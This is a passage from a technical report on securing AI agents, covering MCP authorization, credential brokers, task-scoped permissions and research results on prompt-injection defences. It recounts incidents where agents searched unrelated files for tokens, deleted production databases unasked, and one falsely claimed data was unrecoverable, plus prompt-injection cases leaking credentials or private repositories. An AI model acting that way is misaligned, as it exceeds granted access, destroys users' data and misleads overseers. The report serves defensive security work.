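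The evidence weakens when agents pass work to other agents. Surapani and colleagues describe how the main agent may give a sub-agent only part of the task, and the sub-agent may then call a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. Token exchange can preserve the chain of agents by nesting one "act" field inside another, but under the standard, the server bases its decision only on the person and the current agent and treats earlier agents as background information. Kasselman and colleagues also recommend transaction tokens for calls between the small services inside a tool. Each token covers one operation with fixed details, so a thief who finds one in a crash report can't use it to start a different operation or change a payment amount.

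Some agents don't act on anyone's behalf, such as one that checks disk space every night. An agent like this should get a token in its own name. If the token carries an employee's name, usually that of whoever set up the job, the log will wrongly show that employee running the check every night.

### What the Model Context Protocol covers and leaves open

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a program called an MCP server offers tools to any compatible agent. *Authorization*, part of the MCP specification dated 28 July 2026, applies OAuth to these connections. An agent's software must state which server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens that were not issued for it. The server also must not pass the agent's token to another service. Without that rule, a single token could travel through several systems, and each of them could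 use it.

The July revision also addresses "mix-up" attacks, in which a dishonest authorization server gets a client to send it a code that an honest one issued. This problem is common in MCP, where one client often connects to many servers. The Model Context Protocol (2026) now requires clients to check who issued a response when the response includes that information. It also prohibits clients from reusing credentials from one authorization server with another.

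That gives decent protection to anyone who uses it, but authorization in MCP is optional, so a server can comply with the protocol and still accept requests from anybody who can connect to it. The rules also apply only to servers that communicate over HTTP. If the MCP server is a local program that exchanges text directly with the agent's software, the specification says it should take its credentials "from the environment", which often means variables or files on the same machine. Programming agents on laptops commonly use tools this way, so a company could adopt the July specification in full without removing any access keys from staff laptops.

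The specification allows ordinary bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. It doesn't define how the authorization server makes its decisions or which credential the MCP server uses to access the database behind it. That credential may well be a static key with broad permissions, and an auditor who looks only at the connection between the agent and the MCP server will miss it.

Requesting scopes as they are needed can also conflict somewhat with least privilege. When a token doesn't cover an operation, the server can return a 403 error listing the scopes the operation requires. The client should then request those scopes together with all the ones it requested before. This saves the user from repeated prompts, but an agent that does many different things in one session can build up a token covering all of them. The authorization server may grant less than the client requests, and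 for agents it probably should.

Consent is a separate problem because, under the standard arrangement, each employee approves each server individually. The Model Context Protocol project admits that this leaves security teams with no central policy or audit trail and lets staff connect a personal account to a work tool. Its Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, which became stable in June 2026, moves the decision to the company's identity provider and uses the two-request exchange described above. Okta was the first identity provider to support it. Anthropic and Visual Studio Code support it as clients, and Atlassian, Figma and Supabase are among the companies that support it on their servers. The extension is a clear improvement on individual consent, but it is also optional. It identifies the user and the client program, so if Joe runs five agents in the same program, their tokens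 may look identical.

Two drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, address some of these gaps. The broader one, by Kasselman and colleagues from companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, mostly combines existing standards and requires exactly one identifier for each agent. An IETF working group has adopted it, and a successor document replaced the original in September 2026. The draft is therefore a reasonable guide to where the standards are heading, but it can still change after a supplier advertises "compliance" with it.

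A draft by Carleton, who works at Anthropic, covers agents that act on their own behalf. The platform that hosts a company's agents signs a statement about each one, and an administrator at the receiving service approves that platform once. New agents then need no separate registration, which would remove the paperwork that pushes people towards shared keys. However, the receiving service would have to accept agents it had no record of, based on the platform's statement. Carleton calls the draft exploratory and leaves many sections blank, including most of the one on security. A matching extension for MCP is still a proposal.

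### Keeping the secret away from the model

Kasselman and colleagues state that the model must not have access to the agent's credentials, because an attacker could use prompt injection to make it disclose them. Leaving the key out of the prompt is not enough if the agent can run shell commands, because the model can then in effect read anything the agent's process can read, including environment variables and configuration files. Instructing the model never to print secrets is not enough either, because it may not follow the instruction.

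A credential broker is a service that makes authenticated calls for an agent, so that the agent never sees the credential. The web shop's agent would send the broker a request to restore release 41 of the checkout service. The broker would check the request, attach the credential, call the release server and return the result. The broker has to run somewhere the agent's process can't read the credential.

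*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform built this way. When a user sends a message to an agent, the platform looks up the secrets the agent's tools need, requests a new network identity, and starts a Kubernetes pod, a group of containers that run together. One container runs the software that drives the model, and each MCP server runs in its own container beside it, called a sidecar. The platform puts each secret only into the container that needs it, usually a sidecar, and never into the one that drives the model. The containers have separate files and processes and share only an internal network connection, which the agent uses to call tools and receive results.

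The pod's network identity is a certificate that the platform creates when the pod starts. Other internal services use it to identify the calling agent, and by default they refuse connections unless a policy allows them. After five minutes without activity, the platform stops the pod and deletes the identity. Each run therefore has its own identity, which the simple SPIRE rule above did not provide.

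Benkovich and Valkov, who work for the company that makes Agyn, conclude that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials or access unauthorised services. Their conclusion rests on the design, because they compare the features of five platforms but report no attempts to attack any of them. The claim about credentials is convincing as long as no tool returns its own secret, for instance in an error message. The claim about services depends on how well each customer writes the policies. Benkovich and Valkov also list unfinished work, including finer network policies and firm spending limits. Still, the separation is a clear improvement on kagent, another platform in their comparison, which by their account puts model credentials into the pod's environment variables.

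A hijacked agent can still do a lot of harm without seeing a secret. Through the broker, the web shop's agent could read customer details in the checkout logs and copy them into a ticket that an outsider can see. It could also restore an old release with a known security flaw. These actions are all permitted, so the broker would attach a valid credential to each request. But the attacker can no longer take the key away, use it after the pod has stopped, or call operations the broker doesn't offer.

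That last benefit depends on the broker offering a few specific operations. Some brokers add the credential to any request and forward it to a cloud provider, which keeps the key secret but doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. A broker must also send credentials only to a fixed address. If the agent can choose the address, an attacker can get the agent to request a page from the attacker's server, and the broker will send the key there. The MCP developers' guide similarly has the company set the authorization server's address in advance so that a compromised tool cannot redirect the client.

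An agent's storage can outlast its identity. When Agyn stops an agent's pod, it keeps the agent's files and conversation history and attaches them to the next pod, so that the agent can continue where it left off. If the earlier run saved a malicious instruction in its notes, the next run will read it, even though it has a new certificate.

A central broker that holds the secrets of two hundred agents is also an obvious target. Agyn's sidecars spread the secrets out, although the platform still has to fetch them from somewhere. A company that buys a central broker should protect it at least as well as the most important system the broker can reach.

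### How much a short lifetime helps

A 90-day key lasts 129,600 minutes, so someone who steals it just after the company issues it can use it for up to 8,640 times as long as a 15-minute token. If the theft happens at a random point in the credential's life, the average time remaining is 45 days for the key and seven and a half minutes for the token, which is the same ratio. The SANS survey suggests that the gap is wider at many companies, because they don't replace most of their keys even every 90 days.

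Short-lived credentials help most when attackers find them long after they leak. Attackers often find credentials in old logs, backups and code repositories, but a 15-minute token in last week's log has already expired. Short lifetimes also simplify revocation. In the MCP guide's example, the identity provider's signed statement and the access token each last 300 seconds. If the identity provider stops issuing statements for an agent, the agent's access ends within about ten minutes, even if nobody contacts the servers it uses. Carleton notes that there is no standard way yet to notify a server that an agent has been permanently retired, so many systems depend on expiry.

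A short lifetime does much less against an attacker who stays on the machine, who can take each new token as it arrives or ask the SPIRE helper for a certificate just as the agent does. It also does much less against anyone who steals a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens. Carleton's draft forbids refresh tokens, and the MCP guide's exchange doesn't use them, but the main MCP specification allows them. An auditor should therefore check how long the longest-lived credential in the chain lasts, because a 15-minute token gives poor protection if the secret used to obtain it hasn't changed since 2024.

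Surapani and colleagues discuss another safeguard, proof-of-possession tokens, which work only for a caller who also holds a particular private key. A thief who copies one from a log can't use it, even before it expires. Carleton's draft doesn't have this protection yet and lists it as an open issue.

Very short credential lifetimes make agents less reliable. If the identity provider is down for twenty minutes, every agent with a 15-minute token loses access, perhaps during the outage that the operations agent is supposed to fix. Carleton recommends making the signed statements as short-lived as the need for availability allows. A company that has never rehearsed the loss of its identity provider might sensibly start with an hour and shorten the lifetime after a successful test. Otherwise somebody will create a permanent key for emergencies, and the agents will end up using it.

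Giving an agent its own identity and short-lived credentials does not slow down a destructive command. An agent that makes a mistake or follows instructions in a stranger's text already has a valid credential. If deleting the web shop's only order database takes three seconds, the agent can finish well before a 15-minute token expires, or even a one-minute one.

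## Limiting permissions to the task in hand

The permissions attached to a valid token determine what an agent can do with it. Most organisations set permissions by role, a named bundle of rights for one kind of job, because that is how they manage staff. During every task, an agent with a role holds all the permissions that any of its tasks might need.

### Why roles are too broad

Suppose the web shop adds a second agent, which handles any ticket sent to the infrastructure team. On Monday it reports which disks are nearly full, and on Wednesday it deletes expired backups. Its role has to include the right to delete backups, so it also has that right on Monday, when it only needs to read disk usage. A mistake or a prompt injection on Monday could therefore lead the agent to delete the company's backups.

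*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, where programmers store code. An agent that uses a classic GitHub access token can have about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can open, but it needs only two, both read-only, to summarise the open issues in one repository. The paper also cites a report of a malicious instruction in a public repository that led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

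Companies let staff hold similar excess permissions because changing them for every ticket would take too long. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that this obstacle disappears with agents because their tasks arrive as text that software can read. The software can then choose the permissions before the work starts, in about a second or less. This is a good argument for agents that do varied work. The web shop's checkout agent has one narrow job, so it needs nearly the same permissions for every task, and an engineer can write them by hand.

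### Five places to narrow access

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which an organisation can apply least privilege to an agent. For the infrastructure agent, they might look like this:

| Level | What the limit covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Which tools the model can choose from | During a disk-space ticket, the list has no tool for deleting backups |
| The call | Whether this step may use the tool | The agent may restart a service only if the ticket is about that service |
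| Arguments | Which object, path or amount the call may name | The agent may delete files in the expired-backups folder and nowhere else |
| Returned data | How much of the result goes back to the model | A database query returns error counts, with customer names masked |
| Sub-agents | What the agent may pass on | A sub-agent that searches logs can read one server's logs and change nothing |

Hiding tools is the easiest of these, and some products do little else. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. The frameworks let developers restrict which tools an agent had, but by default they did not authorise each call. An agent with a legitimate file-deletion tool could therefore delete any file the tool could reach.

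Checking each call requires a policy decision point, which allows or refuses each requested action according to written rules. Surapani and colleagues recommend using several, because a check close to the model is easier to bypass and a check at the server has less information about the task. A sandbox, for example, can block a command that would wipe a disk, but it can't determine whether the user's task required a particular file transfer.

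Limiting the arguments an agent can pass to a tool would prevent some common accidents. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a casual request to clean up a folder of five files, two of which were junk. Three of the four programming agents tested also deleted a file called ".env.old", the only copy of the production credentials. There was no attacker, and each agent had permission to delete files in that folder. A rule allowing the agents to delete only the two junk files would have saved the credentials.

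OAuth scopes are a poor way to express such rules. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) observes that the number of fine-grained permissions multiplies with every detail they cover. A company with 50 services, three environments and four possible actions needs 600 scopes before adding any limits on amounts or times. It is usually simpler to keep the scopes broad and have the policy decision point inspect the arguments of each request.

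Sub-agents' permissions need a limit that the main agent cannot raise. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models that coordinated sub-agents tended to give them too much access to the workspace. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system that sets the maximum permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any repository text or tool output. The main agent then proposes permissions for each sub-agent within that maximum. If an attacker later hijacks the main agent, that agent can still give sub-agents more permissions than they need, but none beyond what the original task allowed.

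### The same request with broad and narrow credentials

In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) measured the effect of task limits after a model has followed a malicious instruction. In each of 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail or payments, a model received a task and then read text containing an attack. Hagverdiyev recorded the model's next request and submitted it under four kinds of authorisation, resetting the system each time. One was a broad token, and the other three limited the agent to the actions and resources in the task.

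The five small open models carried out harmful requests in 8.9% to 37.8% of valid decisions with the broad token, and in none with task limits. The models chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks, and 1,649 of these did harm under the broad token.

The zero is unsurprising, since the server refused everything that was not on the list. The more informative results are that the server never refused a request the task allowed, and that the models took a safe next step after 54% to 100% of refusals, depending on the model. Hagverdiyev did not check whether they then finished the task correctly. The delay was small. A typical request took about two milliseconds with either a broad or a narrow token, and 14 to 24 milliseconds when a separate policy program made the decision.

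However, Hagverdiyev supplied the correct list of permissions for every task. A company whose agent handles any ticket has to produce that list for tasks nobody has seen before, which is much harder.

### Predicting permissions from the task

Noyan tested a system that automatically limits permissions to those a task needs. It grants a permission only if it passes three layers. The first sets fixed limits for each department. The second is a classifier, a small language model that reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. The third applies hand-written rules to remove dangerous combinations.

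The test in Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* used an invented company with six departments and 600 tasks, each labelled with the fewest permissions it required. A software pipeline wrote the tasks and labelled them in separate passes. Human reviewers checked 60 of the tasks and agreed closely with the labels once they had settled their disagreements. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and kept the other 100 for the test.

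Noyan assigned weights to 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email. The four high-risk permissions each have a weight of 3, the eight medium-risk ones 2 and the three low-risk ones 1. An agent with all 15 has a weighted exposure of 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31. The score for any set of limits is the share of those 31 points that the limits remove.

For example, an engineering task to count the orders that failed yesterday needs only permission to read a database, which has a weight of 3. Permission to make web requests also has a weight of 3, and the engineering department's full role has a weight of 26.

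| What the agent gets | Weight | Exposure removed | Can it do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 31 | 0% | Yes |
| The engineering role | 26 | 16.1% | Yes |
| Database reading and web requests | 6 | 80.6% | Yes, with one permission too many |
| Database reading only | 3 | 90.3% | Yes |
| Nothing | 0 | 100% | No |

The last row shows the metric's weakness, since an agent that can do nothing gets the best score. The score makes sense only alongside the number of tasks that lost a permission they needed.

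On the 100 test tasks, department limits alone removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. Noyan's figures for excess permissions imply that no system could have removed more than about 86% without blocking work, since the tasks need some permissions.

The comparison with 31 points is a little generous, because few companies give every agent every permission. For a company that already limits its agents by role, the more relevant figure is 78.3%, the share of the remaining exposure that the classifier removed. Noyan goes too far in equating exposure removed with security risk removed, because the weights are a judgement about severity and the test did not measure how likely an attack was.

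The system also blocked a lot of legitimate work. The classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 of the 100 tasks. Department limits removed permissions that two more tasks needed, raising the total to 23. Because there were only 100 tasks, the true rate for similar work could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 32%.

Before running the experiments, Noyan set two requirements for deployment. Fewer than 10% of tasks should be blocked for lack of a necessary permission, and precision, the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, should average at least 0.90 across permission types. The system reached a precision of 0.915 but blocked far more than 10% of tasks. Noyan tested six confidence thresholds for the classifier to grant a permission. The strictest raised precision to 0.941 but blocked 27% of tasks, while the loosest blocked 16% and lowered precision to 0.832.

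Using a larger model reduced one type of error but increased the other. At one setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small classifier, but it granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23%. Haiku 4.5 is no longer a current model, and a newer one might do better on both measures.

Noyan concludes that more precise permissions would help more than a better classifier. The permission to read a database alone accounted for 34% of the weighted excess, because it covered both harmless and sensitive tables. Splitting it in two would let the system grant access to the harmless tables and withhold access to the sensitive ones. When a trial limited external email to a fixed list of recipients, the share of blocked tasks fell from 21% to 18% and precision rose. The argument is convincing for excess permissions but weaker for missing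 ones, which were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions, so no single fix would bring the rate below 10%.

### What the invented company leaves out

Real tickets are messier than Noyan's tasks. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) summarises AuthBench, in which ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predicted the permissions a task would need. The models both withheld necessary access and granted unnecessary access, and they made more errors when requests were incomplete or loosely worded. Noyan's classifier also had the advantage of being tested on the same six departments it was trained on, so a company that opens a new department might see worse results until it retrains the classifier.

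A task may also have more than one correct set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) looked for the smallest sufficient set in the tables that Microsoft and Google publish. In Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had several such sets, which always allowed different operations. The figure for Google was 3.2%. For example, an agent might be able to do a job by reading either a mailbox or a calendar. If a label lists only one, the other would be scored as an error, and whoever approves the access should see both.

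The most serious gap is that none of the 600 tasks contained an attempt to manipulate the classifier. Noyan warns that an attacker who can influence the task description can make the classifier grant too many permissions. At the web shop, this could happen if a support worker pasted a customer's complaint into a ticket and the complaint included a request to export the order database. The classifier might well treat the export as part of the task. The department limit would still apply, but it may be broad.

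The classifier sets permissions before the agent opens any logs or web pages. This gives some protection, because an instruction hidden in a log arrives too late to change the permissions. To keep that protection, the company should send the classifier only the words an employee wrote and treat pasted text as data for the agent to read later.

### Rules written by hand

Instead of using the classifier, an organisation can write rules for what an agent is allowed to do. These rules do not change when someone rewords a ticket, and an auditor can read them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends Datalog, a language for logical rules, because a check always finishes, gives one answer and runs quickly. The organisation can also test Datalog rules for mistakes before using them. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that PCAS, a system whose rules use a similar language,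 raised compliance with company policy from 48% to 93% across leading models.

Noyan's three hand-written rules reduced exposure much less than the classifier did. One rule removes the permission to make web requests from any agent outside the data department that can also read a database, so that the agent can't send the data out. The rules removed no further exposure when added to the classifier, because it never granted a pair of permissions that the rules forbid. With the classifier off, the rules cut the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

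Nearly all of the blocked tasks used only one permission from the forbidden pair. They failed because the department's role included both, and the rule removed one before the work began. Noyan suggests letting the agent start with both and refusing the second only if the agent has already used the first. This would avoid most of the blocking, but Noyan has not tested it. (Dangerous combinations can also arise across several agents, which no rule about a single agent will catch.)

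Fixed rules also fail when an agent's work varies. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) gave an agent 20 office tasks involving files and email. A policy that prohibited all changes blocked every task. A policy that allowed everything except deletion let the agent complete an average of 12.2 tasks, but also let it forward security emails when a colleague's email contained an instruction to do so. For a policy between these extremes, somebody has to write exceptions and keep them up to date. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls this manual work error-prone.

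### Rules derived while the agent works

In Conseca, Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, a language model writes a policy for each task. The model receives the user's request and some trusted facts, such as file names and colleagues' addresses, but not the contents of emails. Ordinary code then checks every action against the policy. If the task is to answer urgent work emails, the policy might allow replies to company addresses and prohibit deletion.

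With Conseca, the agent completed an average of 12.0 of the 20 tasks, compared with 14.0 without any policy. It refused to forward the security emails except when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The result is promising, but it comes from a small prototype with invented data. The main limitation is that a request to follow whatever instructions are in the manager's email can't have a precise policy, because the model that writes the policy is not allowed to read the email.

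*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by changing the policy as the work proceeds. A language model drafts the first rules from the task and proposes new ones after each tool result. A solver, a separate program that compares logical rules, checks whether the proposed policy allows anything the old one did not. Progent applies the new policy at once if it only removes permissions, but an approver must first accept any policy that adds them.

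Suppose the infrastructure agent starts with permission to read the alerts for all servers. If the alert names server 12, Progent can immediately limit the agent to that server. If the agent then needs to restart a service there, the new permission requires approval. A malicious log entry could cause the language model to propose permission to delete backups, but the solver would classify this as an expansion and hold it for approval.

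Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another test. The agents remained about as useful as before. On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. Progent can also approve every expansion of an agent's permissions automatically, but a company that chose this setting would lose most of the protection.

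Some products instead use a second model to check whether each action is acceptable. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) describes a stress test of one product's automatic mode, in which most actions outside the task received approval and many changes never reached the checking model. According to the paper, these checks improve when the second model gets an explicit statement of what the user authorised. They still depend on a model's judgement.

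### Telling the agent what a permission costs

Enforcement limits what an agent may do, but often leaves it several permitted ways to do a job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose the least powerful option. Each of their 544 scenarios had six tools that could complete the task, three of them with unnecessarily broad powers. The narrower tools sometimes failed with a temporary error, as real tools do.

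Six of the eleven models used a broad tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios. Infrastructure tasks were among the worst, with rates of 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 14.3% for GPT-5.2 and 7.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in 5 scenarios, but turned to one in 35 after two narrower tools failed. This is a concern for operations agents, which do much of their work while something is broken.

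Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent has a small permanent set of permissions and can borrow others within limits set by its owner. Each loan expires, in their example after at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. The agent is shown a price for each permission and pays from a budget that refills slowly, and it can save money by returning a permission early. When the budget runs out, the service that issues credentials revokes everything the agent has borrowed.

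The price per minute is

*s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …),

with one term for each borrowed permission. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps asking for more. The multiplier *s* depends on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination, such as having untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to change or send things outside, all in one session. It is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and 3 when it has two. The system refuses the third at any price.

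In one example, an agent has to repair a public code project. It has already read public comments, which are untrusted text, so *s* is 1.5 and reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to change public code adds an outside channel and raises *s* to 3. Reading and writing together then use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. If the agent borrows both permissions for 20 minutes, it uses 240 units. If it reads first, borrows write access only when it is ready to make the repair, and returns both permissions early, it uses 93.

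These figures come from a simulation whose settings the researchers chose to illustrate the idea. The researchers also acknowledge practical problems. An attacker could drain the budget and stop legitimate work, and a budget limits how long an agent can access data, but a leak takes only seconds. Forbidden combinations stay forbidden for the whole session, so moving private code into a public project would require a special exception.

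The proposal works best if agents respond to prices, and an experiment has tested this. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added a price from 1 to 10 and a label such as "write" or "administer" to every tool in Yang and colleagues' scenarios. They ran eight models with and without these labels, and with and without an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, show the pattern:

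| What the model received | Used a broad tool too early | Finished without a broad tool | Finished at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 18.8% | 96.0% |
| Prices | 19.1% | 21.5% | 94.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% | 93.0% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% | 90.4% |

Prices alone halved the early use of broad tools, but mostly by delaying it. The model tried all three narrow tools, got three temporary errors and then used a broad one, although retrying a narrow tool would have worked. The instruction, which told the model to retry, made more difference. On DeepSeek-v3.2, prices even increased the share of scenarios in which the model eventually used a broad tool, from 62.9% to 71.3%.

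Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, used a broad tool too early in only 1.5% of scenarios, but it finished just 19.9% of them, usually because it stopped and reported the errors. Stopping is safe, but it would leave the web shop's checkout page broken until somebody read the report.

Newer models may behave differently from those tested. The experiment had no budget, so it tested the prices in elastic least privilege but not the enforcement. Labels and an instruction take little effort to add, so they are still worth including, provided that the server blocks any action the agent must never take.

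### Choosing how much work to block

These systems come from different tests, so their success rates aren't comparable. Their running costs are easier to set side by side.

| Approach | Blocked work | Delay | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task limits written in advance (Hagverdiyev) | No permitted request refused | A few milliseconds | Somebody writes a list for every kind of task |
| Role limits and a classifier (Noyan) | 23 of 100 tasks lacked a permission | Probably under a second per task | Label tasks and retrain when company policy changes |
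| A policy for each task (Tsai and Bagdasarian) | 12.0 of 20 tasks completed, against 14.0 | One model call before work starts | Decide which information to trust, and audit the policies |
| A policy that changes during the task (Shi and colleagues) | 6% of updates needed approval | Model calls during the task, plus any wait for approval | Decide who approves new permissions |
| Prices and an instruction (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues) | Completion fell about 5 points on two large models and rose on others | Extra attempts with narrow tools | Label every tool and protect the labels from tampering |

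Blocked work is also a security problem, because it leads people to loosen the agent's permissions. If the infrastructure agent handles 200 tickets a month and lacks a permission it needs for 23% of them, engineers will have to step in on about 46. After a few weeks, somebody will probably give the agent its old role back. Asking the user about every refusal doesn't fully solve the problem either. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one vendor's report that users of its programming agent approved 93% of permission requests.

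As with the registry check, a company could start by only logging what the system would have refused, which Noyan calls observe-only deployment. After a month or two, the company could see from the log how often the system was wrong on its own tickets. It could then enforce the decisions for the few permissions that can do the most damage, such as deleting data or changing access rights, and let the role's permissions cover low-risk reading. This gives up some of the 84.4%, but engineers are more likely to accept the limits.

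Logs record which permissions an agent used, but the agent may not have needed all of them. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a more direct test for the rule files that tell programming agents how to work. The test is to remove one permission, run the task again and check whether the resulting program still passes its own tests. If it does, the permission was probably unnecessary. An infrastructure team could do the same on a test copy of its servers, as long as its tests cover everything the task is supposed to achieve.

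Limiting an agent's permissions to its task helps least when the task itself is dangerous. If a deletion ticket names the wrong folder, an infrastructure agent can delete backups the company still needs without exceeding its permissions.

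## Preventing deletions and other irreversible actions

When an agent uses its permissions to delete the wrong thing, the deletion can still fail because the agent is in a test environment, wait for a person's approval, or stay reversible for a few days. Three incidents show what happens without these controls.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, the programming agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which supplies car-rental software. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also dates the deletion to 24 April. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the account of Railway, the hosting company, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

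The agent was doing a routine job in staging, the company's test environment, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an API token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway a single deletion request, and Railway's server carried it out without requiring confirmation. The deletion, which Crane says took nine seconds, erased the production data and the volume's backups.

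| Step | Control that would have helped |
|---|---|
| A credential mismatch interrupts the job, and the agent sets out to delete a volume | The agent's software ends the run and alerts a person when a login fails |
| The agent finds a token in an unrelated file | A sandbox hides files the job doesn't need, or a credential broker holds the token |
| The token works across the whole account | The token can manage domains and do nothing else |
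| Railway's server accepts the request without confirmation | The server waits for a person's approval |
| The deletion takes effect at once | The server keeps the data for some days |
| The volume's backups disappear too | A separate account holds the backups |

Any one of the first five controls would probably have saved the database, and the sixth would have saved a recent copy.

Crane writes that every Railway token can in effect do anything, but Abdelwahab says Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that customers can narrow a project token to a single environment. PocketOS's token had access to the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

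Abdelwahab also says the right scope existed, which is doubtful. If the token managed domains for production services, it needed access to production, and even a token limited to production might have been able to delete the volume. None of the three token types Abdelwahab lists limits which operations a caller can perform. Only Railway's OAuth option, intended for third-party apps, does.

The data loss was temporary. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. For more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. By 27 April, Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's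 entire database*, reports that both companies confirmed this. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for all its customers, although Abdelwahab doesn't say whether the data came from there.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but other agents have behaved similarly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Organisations should therefore assume that any agent they deploy may find and try any credential it can read.

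### Replit and the disputed AWS outage

In July 2025, an agent on the development platform Replit deleted the production database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, a community for software companies. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. He hadn't realised that the test version and the live app shared one database.

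The agent then told Lemkin that the database could not be restored. Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually, so nobody should rely on an agent's word about whether the damage it caused is permanent. In a 20 July post reproduced by SFist (2025), Replit's chief executive announced that the company was automatically separating development and production databases.

People disagree about the cause of the December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which makes it harder to assess. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one region in mainland China. Rosner-Uddin (2026), in *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, reported for the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's agent Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Four people familiar with the matter said the interruption lasted 13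 hours. Employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers had not required the usual approval from a second person.

Amazon attributes the outage to user error, in this case a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* quotes Amazon's statement that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The Financial Times reported a second AI-related outage at AWS, which Amazon denies, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that this event took place elsewhere in Amazon.

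Both accounts include the facts that matter most for prevention: an agent was involved, and someone's permissions were too broad. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that it had not been mandatory before. The accounts differ mainly on whether to blame the agent. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen to. Whether the agent is to blame may affect legal liability, but it doesn't change the remedy.

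PocketOS had written rules, Lemkin had declared a code freeze, and Kiro by default requested approval before acting. None of these barriers was on the server that carried out the deletion.

### Separating test from production

PocketOS had a test environment, but the agent working there could read a token that also worked in production. Two environments are separate only if they accept different credentials. The agent's test work should run in its own cloud account, with a separate database. No file, environment variable or tool available to it there should contain a production credential. The test database should hold invented or masked records, because an agent can leak a copy of the customer table as easily as the original.

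Replit's documentation describes a simple setup in which the agent's sessions receive the address of the development database and the published app receives the address of the production database.

To check that a test agent is separated from production, a security engineer can find every credential the agent can read and try to list production resources with each one. Every request should fail. The engineer should repeat this check regularly, because a single developer can undo the separation by saving a production token where the agent can read it.

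Separation can't protect production from an agent whose job is to repair it, such as the web shop's operations agent. That agent can still develop and test a fix on a copy, but applying the fix affects the live system and needs other controls.

### Approval outside the agent's control

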